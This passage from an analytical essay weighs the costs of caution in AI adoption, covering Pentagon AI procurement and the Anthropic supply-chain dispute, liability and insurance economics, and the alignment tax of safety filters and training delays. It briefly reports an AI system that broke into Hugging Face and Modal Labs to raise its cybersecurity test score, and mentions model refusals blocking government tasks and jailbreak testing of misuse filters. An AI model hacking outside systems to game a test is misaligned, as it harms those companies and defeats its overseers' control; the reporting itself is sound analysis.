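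Hegseth continued the reorganisation on 30 September by announcing an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to address an acquisition system that cannot keep pace with technology, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. In November he issued guidance meant to speed up the lengthy approval of weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). At the start of December the command still existed mostly on paper, and officials were working to near-term deadlines for setting it up (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

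### Does checking slow adoption?

Plumb and Horowitz (2025) criticise Pentagon delay but argue that the department doesn't have to choose between speed and care. Both are former officials, and Plumb ran the Pentagon's AI office. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations before the memorandum, they say the department's main failure is that it runs impressive pilots and then doesn't spread them. Their counterexample is a programme that joins up data for command centres. Engineers worked directly with its users and changed procedures along with the software. The programme produced a minimum working version in 18 months and was in use around the world six months later, under the old rules and with its safeguards in place.

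One success, described by people who helped run the department at the time, doesn't prove that the rules cause no delay. But later events fit their diagnosis. The department missed its July deadline despite having a board that could waive rules, so something other than those rules was probably holding the projects back. The January strategy was the Pentagon's third AI acceleration plan in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). That suggests the earlier orders to hurry weren't enough.

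A legal commentary, *Governance as a “Blocker”*, objects to the waivers themselves. It argues that oversight used to be the default and programmes had to justify skipping a check, but once a board exists to remove checks, each one becomes negotiable. The "any lawful use" clause also shifts risk management from the supplier to the government, while retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking the workforce that would do it. The commentary argues that this gap between the power to waive checks and the capacity to oversee programmes threatens the integrity of procurement.

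Kane and Chaudhry accept more of Hegseth's case. They think many of the rules should have been removed long ago, and they would give fast-changing models provisional security clearance by default. But they would keep the separate check of whether a model does what its supplier claims. This seems the better approach, because it would speed up the step with the longest documented delay and keep the one that most directly concerns reliability.

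They also argue that skipping tests can slow adoption, because troops bypass systems they don't trust. Some evidence for this comes from a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which test pilots supervised AI that flew air combat manoeuvres. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the pilots often overrode the AI too early because its tactics were unfamiliar. But this happened during testing, so testing won't produce trust unless it also teaches people when the system is right.

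Soldiers can also trust a system too much. In 2003 Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely automatically, and their crews had learned to accept the system's output. The case shows that commanders need testing, but also that testing can miss the conditions that matter, since the Patriot had been tested for decades.

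Recent experience suggests that militaries are more likely to trust AI too much than too little. During Operation Epic Fury, a 38-day US campaign, Central Command used Anthropic's Claude inside Maven, Palantir's targeting system, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In the most recent public test of Maven, by the army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, the system identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. It has probably improved since, but nobody outside the programme knows by how much.

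Intelligence officials want Maven to support 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour. If a person spends 20 seconds on each, six people can keep up. If each needs ten minutes of scrutiny, reviewing them takes about 167 people. A commander can therefore formally keep a human in the loop but lose most of the benefit of human review. But people also make deadly mistakes without AI. A US strike on an Iranian school killed 156 people, and the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not to a discrete AI error. A military has to compare an AI system with the process it would replace.

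### Are rival militaries less careful?

One argument for speed is that America's rivals don't face the same requirement. Trump wrote in NSPM-11 that competitors deploy military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but he gave no evidence.

Chinese military writers worry about reliability. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). He found that Chinese defence experts doubted that commanders could trust AI systems, and complained about poor military data and about networks that an enemy could disrupt. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) reported that the Chinese military struggles to recruit skilled people, which makes automation attractive, but that its leaders prefer to keep decisions at the top, which makes them reluctant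 to delegate to machines. In November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

These sources are weak evidence about what Chinese units do. Experts may exaggerate shortcomings to win funding, the articles predate the latest models, and China gives up little by making a statement about nuclear weapons. Still, the sources make it unlikely that Chinese commanders ignore the risk of failure. An army that distrusts its own AI has to test it or leave it unused, and both cause delay. Plumb and Horowitz nevertheless believe that Chinese adoption is accelerating, and they expect the side that adopts AI more widely to win.

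Ukraine openly tolerates failure, at least with cheap drones. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small explosive drones failed to reach their targets. Yet tactical drones accounted for 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. The threshold formula shows why such failure rates can be acceptable. To use invented figures, if a drone costs $500 and a hit is worth $500,000, the drone is worth launching when more than about one in a thousand succeeds.

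The threshold is low because the weapon is cheap, not because Ukrainians are indifferent to quality. The same calculation would apply to an American unit with the same drone, and a rule requiring 99% reliability would be too strict. A Patriot battery that might shoot down a friendly aircraft needs a very high success rate whoever operates it. Ukrainian soldiers also have reason to value reliability. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that letting software steer a drone through its final approach, when jamming often cuts the pilot's link, raised the success rate from 10 to 20% to about 70 to 80%. In that case AI spread because it made the drones more reliable.

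Russia's use of the Uran-9 in Syria is a warning about fielding systems early, because Russia learned from the deployment but did not gain a working weapon. Operators of the Uran-9, a remote-controlled armoured vehicle with a cannon, repeatedly lost contact with it, at times for more than an hour. In 2018 researchers at a defence ministry institute concluded that such robots would not manage ordinary combat tasks for another 10 to 15 years.

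Democracies do not always check more, either. An investigation by +972 Magazine, cited by Kane and Chaudhry, found that Israel's Lavender system flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers estimated that 10% of the flags, or about 3,700 people, were wrong, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each flag. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account. The case suggests that tolerance for error depends heavily on who is harmed by the errors. Commanders feel the loss if a crew shoots down their own side's aircraft, but people an AI wrongly flags as targets have no say in how reliable it has to be.

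### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tests whether procurement rules penalise a careful supplier. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had access to Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser terms than the commercial one. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

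In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It refused autonomous warfare because, as its chief executive, Amodei, told officials, Claude was not yet reliable enough for this work, given how grave a mistake could be. He later wrote publicly that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". His objection to surveillance was partly different, because he argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and a more reliable model would not remove that concern.

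The Pentagon made its own argument about reliability. It said commanders need to know that a tool will work in the middle of an operation, and that a supplier able to forbid a lawful use makes this less certain. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the same case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. For the user, a refusal is a failure even when the developer intended it as a safeguard. The Pentagon's concern had some basis in experience. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic fixed the problem.

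At a meeting on 24 February Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 27 February to agree. When it refused, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth labelled it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems. He also barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours its rival OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal that reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed the layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of leading AI developers approved for its most secret networks from one to eight.

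Anthropic told the court that the measures, if fully enforced, could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100% and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about the ban. One partner with a contract worth millions a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. These losses went far beyond the disputed agreement, though a court order in March limited them.

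Anthropic sued in two courts under two laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims, finding that the government had punished it for criticising the Pentagon in public. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic can't alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it, and the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model before use. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, a senior official emailed Amodei that the two sides were very close to a deal.

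On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a 2018 law by two votes to one (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's opinions, and noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users asked for. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas had worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic makes a similar argument against autonomous weapons, but the judge used it as a reason to exclude the supplier.

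The courts' disagreement matters for careful suppliers. If Lin is right, the heaviest penalties were for speaking out, and a company that quietly kept its limits might have lost only a contract, but if the appeals court is right, the limits themselves can justify a ban. The military and its contractors still can't use Claude in Pentagon work, although the government has continued to work with Anthropic elsewhere, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos in April. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it. The case was still open in November.

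Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon could still refuse to buy from it, because both courts accept that the Pentagon can choose its suppliers. NSPM-11 tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, one of which bars suppliers from being able to block the use of a system that troops depend on. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight expects the Pentagon to favour suppliers that update quickly and allow unrestricted lawful use, and suggests that companies may need separate commercial and military products. Anthropic already had a separate military product, but the Pentagon would not accept its two remaining restrictions.

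## Does legal liability slow careful users more than careless ones?

Examiners check banks and procurement officers check military suppliers, but lawsuits can reach almost any organisation that uses AI. Liability should burden careless users most because they cause more accidents, but a lawsuit only hurts a defendant whom the victim can find and who can pay. It may have little effect on a struggling start-up and almost none on an anonymous criminal.

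### Who pays when an AI system causes harm

Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to read scans, and the system misses a tumour. The patient can sue the clinic for *negligence*, but must show that it failed to take reasonable care, perhaps because no doctor looked at the scans. The patient can also bring a *product liability* claim against the company that sold the system, where the main issue is whether the product was defective. In the EU, the seller of a defective product has to pay however careful it was, which is called *strict liability*. American courts apply strict liability to some defects and disagree about when software counts as a product.

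The clinic's insurer pays the clinic's share up to the policy limit, unless the policy excludes AI. The clinic may then try to recover the money from the vendor, but their contract may not allow it. In finance, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear the losses an AI agent causes.

Under negligence, a clinic that can show it took reasonable care owes nothing, even if an accident happens. Under strict liability, care makes an accident less likely but does not reduce what the clinic owes when one occurs.

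### The judgment-proof problem

A *judgment-proof* party is one that cannot pay, or is beyond the reach of, a court's award of damages. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the problem formally in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In his model, an injurer who takes care x has an accident with probability p(x), and the accident causes a loss l. The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected loss:

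x + p(x)l

A strictly liable firm whose assets are worth less than the harm it could cause can lose only those assets. If it is risk-neutral, it minimises the cost of care plus the expected loss of its assets, rather than the cost of care plus the full expected harm, so it takes too little care.

Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets sells an AI system that controls medical pumps. Each year there is a 2% chance of a serious failure, which would cause $100 million of harm. A testing programme costing $50,000 a year would halve that chance. (All the figures are invented.)

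Testing would prevent an average of $1 million of harm a year, so it is well worth the money. But it would save the start-up only about $10,000 a year, because the start-up can lose at most its $1 million, so it skips the tests. Under strict liability, any firm with less than about $5 million would do the same, while a firm that could pay the full $100 million would test.

Liability also affects which companies sell the product. Suppose the system earns $300,000 a year before testing and damages. A large company would expect to pay $50,000 for testing and $1 million in damages, so it would lose $750,000 a year and stay out of the market. That is the right decision, since the system does more harm than it earns. But liability would not stop the start-up, which could not pay those damages. It would expect to lose only $20,000 to lawsuits, so it would launch, and patients would get the untested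 version.

The problem is milder under negligence. If courts regard the testing programme as reasonable care, a firm that tests owes nothing, so testing removes the whole 2% risk of a lawsuit. Testing then pays at $2.5 million in assets instead of $5 million. The large company would now test, launch and make $250,000 a year. But Shavell notes that careful firms no longer pay for the accidents they still cause and may do too much of a risky activity.

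To avoid liability this way, a user has to know what a court will accept as reasonable care. There are decades of cases and standards for scaffolding and car brakes, but a clinic has to guess about an AI agent that its developer replaces every few months. A cautious clinic may delay using one until others have been to court.

Criminals can also escape liability by not being caught. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes injurers who cannot pay from those who are never caught. If a fraudster steals $10,000 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having to repay it, the expected cost of liability is $10. Raising the damages tenfold would increase that cost to $100, which still would not stop the fraud.

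Regulators can find a start-up and require it to carry insurance, but a fraudster would ignore insurance and minimum-asset requirements along with the rest of the law. Full cover at a fair price would cost the pump company $2 million a year without testing and $1 million with it, far more than the product earns, so the company would not launch. But minimum-asset rules can also shut out firms that should take part. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage but on average causes about $100,000. Requiring the owner to hold $2 million would exclude some owners who would gladly pay for the average harm. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also discusses this cost.

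### Does liability reduce innovation?

Evidence is mixed on whether liability leads firms that can pay damages to invent and sell less, and most of it concerns ordinary manufacturers and medical devices.

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s, using each firm's spending on liability insurance to measure its exposure. Higher liability costs went with more research and more new products at low to moderate levels, but with less of both at very high levels. For the average firm, liability costs raised research intensity (research spending relative to the firm's size) by an estimated 15%. One explanation is that a firm facing lawsuits has a reason to design safer products. But the study compared different firms at one time, and firms with novel, risky products may both pay more for insurance and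 do more research for reasons unrelated to the law.

A 2017 study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, which had a better design, supports the same conclusion. They tracked American states that limited doctors' exposure to malpractice suits and found that medical device patenting fell significantly after the reforms. Apparently, doctors who fear lawsuits want equipment that prevents injuries, and manufacturers respond by inventing it.

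Heavy liability costs can lead a company to withdraw a product even when it wins in court. According to an encyclopedia entry by Viscusi, the drug company G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in a single year defending four lawsuits over its Copper-7 contraceptive device. It won all four, but the device's annual sales were only $11 million, and Searle took it off the market.

The clearest case of harm to innovation involves the judgment-proof problem. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied what happened after Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients could no longer collect from Vitek, so many sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants. A leading maker of silicone breast implants also went bankrupt, and patients sued the silicone suppliers. Large suppliers then began to withdraw from the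 whole implant market, because implants were a small part of their sales and the lawsuits could be enormous.

The study compared patents on implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. The fall affected firms of all sizes and patents of high and low value. It also appeared in comparison with foreign implant makers, who could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. Patenting of polymers did not fall, even at DuPont. Using figures from other work, Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, not counting any injuries that patients avoided.

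A solvent supplier paid for the failure of an insolvent implant maker, and every other implant maker, careful or not, then found it harder to buy materials. Foreign competitors suffered less. The AI industry has a similar structure, with a few rich developers selling general-purpose models to thousands of small companies, and Galasso and Luo name it as a natural place for the same thing to happen. A developer that feared lawsuits over medical advice could forbid medical uses and lose little revenue.

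But this was an extreme shock in one industry, and milder litigation seems to do less damage. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), Galasso and Luo matched lawsuits against leading medical device firms with the products those firms launched. After a lawsuit, the defendant became less likely to introduce new products, and so did competitors in the same device category that had not been sued. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the firms' patenting did not slow. Lawsuits therefore seem to delay products more than they stop research.

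None of these studies compares careful firms with careless ones. They measure patents, research budgets and product launches, so their findings may not apply to a hospital deciding whether to use an AI system.

### New rules in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985, starts to apply on 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, anyone who sells an app, a plug-in or an AI tool commercially will be liable without fault, as makers of physical goods already are. Manufacturers can be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update for as long as they control the software.

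A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand takes on this liability for injuries, as ActuIA explains, but not for money the agent loses. If a bank's agent pays the wrong person, the customer has to rely on banking law, the contract or a negligence claim. Free and open-source software supplied outside a business is also exempt. A model that attackers use may therefore have no liable producer, while a company that builds the same model into a product it sells is liable.

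The new rules reach very small sellers. Januschewsky, who advises small Austrian businesses and builds apps with an AI coding tool, thinks the directive matters more to such firms than the EU's AI Act. A one-person business with a defective app could easily cause more harm than it can pay for, and under Shavell's model it may therefore do nothing in response to the rules. Enforcement will also vary at first. Five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not yet sent parliament a bill.

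The directive mainly concerns those who make and sell AI. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove fault when someone's use of AI harmed them. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, so claims against users still depend on each country's negligence rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament argued about reviving it in October. Socialist and Green members want AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on loosening the AI Act, replied that the Act is already a full rulebook.

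AI vendors now have more reason to test their products, which helps careful buyers, but the buyers' own liability for using AI is as uncertain as before. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the member of parliament Brando Benifei discusses how hard it is to assign responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use the same system.

### American lawsuits

Two American cases show whom plaintiffs sue. In the first, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth, a very large health insurer, over an algorithm called nH Predict, which they connect with denials of care to older patients leaving hospital. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege more than 90% of appealed denials were overturned, and that a judge ordered UnitedHealth in March 2026 to hand over documents about the algorithm. *No, the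 UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) points out that social media posts have turned this allegation into a 90% error rate. The allegation covers only denials that patients appealed, which were probably the least justified.

The other defendant, Workday, sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Plaintiffs say it discriminated against Black, female, disabled and older applicants, which Workday denies. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let most of the case go ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She held that California law could cover applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters.

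Both defendants are rich and easy to find, as the theory predicts. But if the plaintiffs are right, being able to pay did not guarantee that the defendants were careful. Even a rich company expects to pay little when its victims rarely sue. Claims Journal notes that there has been little litigation against employers who use screening tools, possibly because applicants don't know that software rejected them. The lawsuits have not deterred employers either, since surveys suggest that more than 80% of American employers use AI in hiring.

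After three years, neither case has settled what reasonable care with an algorithm requires, so organisations still have no approved practice to copy.

### Insurers' exclusions and new policies

Insurance matters most to firms that would otherwise have to avoid a rare, ruinous loss. Fairly priced insurance doesn't lower a firm's average losses, but it keeps one bad accident from destroying the firm. A firm with few assets gains much less. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 faces a possible $100,000 liability, so 70% of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses that person would never have to bear without insurance.

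Insurers are now removing AI cover from ordinary business policies. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for the American market, published forms that exclude claims arising from generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. The broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage and advertising claims (such as libel). Another removes only the advertising claims, and the third applies to finished products and completed work.

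By the end of July 2026, the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage had found 4,078 filings of the forms in 49 states and the District of Columbia, up from none in mid-2025 (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Of these, 2,369 were in force. Insurers make these filings with state regulators, so the count doesn't show how many customers' policies contain the exclusion.

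The exclusion can apply even to careful users. If a builder uses AI for one cost estimate and that estimate contributes to an accident years later, the exclusion may remove cover for the whole claim. Checking the estimate would make the accident less likely but would not restore the cover. A builder with no assets to protect loses little from the change, while a competitor with assets has to choose between avoiding AI, hiding its use and risking its own money.

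Other insurers have begun to sell the coverage these forms exclude. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) describes an intellectual property policy that explicitly covers AI. In November the insurer Cowbell launched a separate policy for small and medium-sized American firms that use AI agents. It pays when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, leaks data or produces inaccurate output, according to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026). Cowbell sells it on a "non-admitted" basis, outside the ordinary system of state-approved policies, so customers usually aren't protected by the state funds that pay claims if an insurer fails.

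Whether such policies help careful firms depends on whether the insurer can tell who is careful. Shavell showed that insurance leads firms to take proper care if premiums reflect their precautions. Otherwise it weakens their incentive to take care, and careful customers pay for the accidents of careless ones. The start-up Harbor, which raised $10 million in October, aims to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026). An insurer with such records could charge a well-run firm less than a reckless one. These products are too new for their prices or claims to show whether insurers are doing this.

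### Can liability speed adoption?

Liability can also help careful users adopt AI sooner, if it moves the risk to someone better able to handle it. A vendor can do this with an *indemnity*, a promise to pay if someone sues the customer. Since 2023, Microsoft has offered to defend business customers of its Copilot assistants against copyright claims over what the assistants produce. This removes a worry that greater accuracy would not, but it doesn't protect a clinic sued for missing a tumour.

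A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects anyone who meets stated conditions from liability. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability as long as they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later, though Galasso and Luo present this as an illustration, not a precise estimate. The exemption brought back suppliers but did not make implants safer, and it left patients with nobody to sue if their implant maker went bankrupt. A safe harbour for AI users who follow specified checks would have smaller drawbacks, because it would reward users for doing the checks, but it would need frequent updates as models change.

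Liability can also give buyers more confidence. A hospital has more reason to trust a vendor that would have to pay for a defect, provided the vendor has the money. That condition favours large vendors over start-ups, so liability can win customers for solvent firms as well as burden them.

Direct evidence on how long liability delays the use of AI is weak. In the interviews mentioned earlier, lawyers and doctors worried about who would answer for a mistake, but the interviews did not measure any delay. American contractors kept expanding their use of AI while insurers filed the exclusions. In a survey cited by Rosanes, 38% reported a measurable effect on their business in 2026, up from 17% in 2025. This does not show that liability has no effect, because many contractors may not have known that their cover was changing. A better test would follow AI use by similar doctors or firms in states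 that change their liability rules, as Galasso and Luo did for device patents.

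## What does caution cost an AI developer?

An AI developer bears the burden of precautions that mostly protect other people. The extra expense, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a model safe is called the *alignment tax*. The EA Forum's entry on the term describes two approaches that the safety researcher Paul Christiano set out in 2020. One is to get developers to accept the tax, for example by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce the tax by improving safe methods.

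### Performance, development and time

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, divided the alignment tax into three kinds (Leike 2022, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*).

A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with the same model before safety work. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, at first did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training. Leike measures this tax by the extra computing a safer model needs to match the original model's performance. If the developer must generate two answers for every task and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If the developer must generate four answers on one task in ten, the tax is 30% (Leike writes 40%, which counts the first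 answer as an extra one).

A *development tax* is the money and effort that safety work takes. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that went on people, data and software, because the computing cost little. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) puts the computing at less than 2% of what GPT-3's original training used. Leike adds that most of these costs do not depend on the model's size, so their share can fall as models grow.

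A *time-to-deployment tax* is the wait between having a trained model and having a safe one. OpenAI's process took about nine months for GPT-3, and by 2022 it could do the same work in three by reusing data and code. Leike warned that the wait could grow again, because developers will need new methods once models do work that people struggle to evaluate.

Leike worried most about the performance tax, because business customers can easily switch to a rival's model. He thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. Delay probably matters more in the 2026 AI race. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles at either of METR's two recent rates, the longest tasks a model six weeks behind the frontier can complete are only 72 to 80% as long as the leader's. A developer can cover a performance tax by buying more chips or accepting a lower profit, but it can't make up a six-week delay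 by spending more.

Development costs matter least to the richest companies. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock market prospectus.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

The Chinese developer Moonshot measured a performance tax when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Because the model is open-weight, Moonshot could not rely on controls that a user might remove, so it took cyberattack material out of the training data instead. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

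| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, and put Moonshot behind DeepSeek on this test. But few customers choose a model for its ability to break into computers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the released model scored 65.7%, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot compared the two versions only on hacking, so we don't know whether the cuts also made the model worse at coding.

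The public benefit was small too, because an attacker who can try several times loses little when the success rate falls from 90.5% to 81%, and the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

### Filters against misuse

Other developers leave the knowledge in the model and put filters around it. In Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), smaller models read each prompt, and each answer as the main model writes it, and stop exchanges about subjects such as chemical weapons. In a test with 10,000 artificial attempts to trick the main model into giving harmful answers, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

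The filters also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, more than twice the level that Leike thought might be prohibitive. They caused the system to refuse another 0.38% of ordinary requests, or about one in 260.

A year later, Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a design that needs less computing. A lightweight check monitors the main model's internal activity in every exchange and sends only suspicious exchanges to a filter that uses more computing. By Anthropic's figures, the design adds about 1% to computing and wrongly refuses 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. At those rates, filters would hardly affect which model a customer buys.

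These figures come from the developer that built the filters and cover a narrow set of subjects. Hacking is harder to filter because a defender testing a network asks many of the same questions as an attacker. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so some honest customers presumably got worse answers. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Filters that cost very little to run can therefore still be expensive if a developer has to hold back a whole product until the filters are good enough.

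### Does safety training weaken reasoning?

The largest losses appear in academic experiments on models that reason step by step before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave an open model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) extra training in refusing harmful requests. They then tested it on competition mathematics, a broader set of mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions.

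Training a model on examples of almost immediate refusals, with hardly any reasoning, reduced its share of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8% but lowered its average test score by about 31 percentage points. Training on another set, SafeChain, whose examples include reasoning about each request before the answer, lowered the score by only about 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time.

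Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), who created that set, trained two smaller models on it in *SafeChain* and found that performance held up on six tests of mathematics and coding. How much ability a model loses therefore seems to depend a lot on the model and the training recipe. Both teams added safety training to models that other people had finished. A large developer can combine safety and ability throughout training, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, so a loss of 31 points is probably near the top of the range.

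### Delays at Anthropic

The clearest example of delay comes from Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview to the partners in Project Glasswing, and it did not release a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone until 9 June. Most customers could not buy Anthropic's strongest model for those nine weeks. Anthropic lost sales as a result but has not published an estimate of how much. It could still use the model itself, so the limited release did not have to slow its research.

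In November Anthropic also delayed *pretraining* its next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. The delay will last at least six weeks and is meant mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary.

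Outsiders can't easily tell how much a six-week pause in pretraining sets Anthropic back. One commenter on a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway, in which case the pause would set it back very little. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause announced this publicly. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, a loss to capabilities work that the six-week figure doesn't include.

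Anthropic's other new restriction is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate.

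The two-week wait is short, but it affects the part of the business that Anthropic considers vital. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI. In October he also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from admitting outside evaluators, but a month later it slowed down slightly.

Accidents cause delays too. In July an AI system acting on its own broke into two technology companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to improve its score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced his company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A fair estimate of how much caution slows a developer would subtract the delays of this kind that it prevents, but nobody has measured those.

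### Six weeks for the company, three days for the world

A delay can be expensive for a company and do little to postpone dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of Anthropic's training delay. Its median estimate is that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

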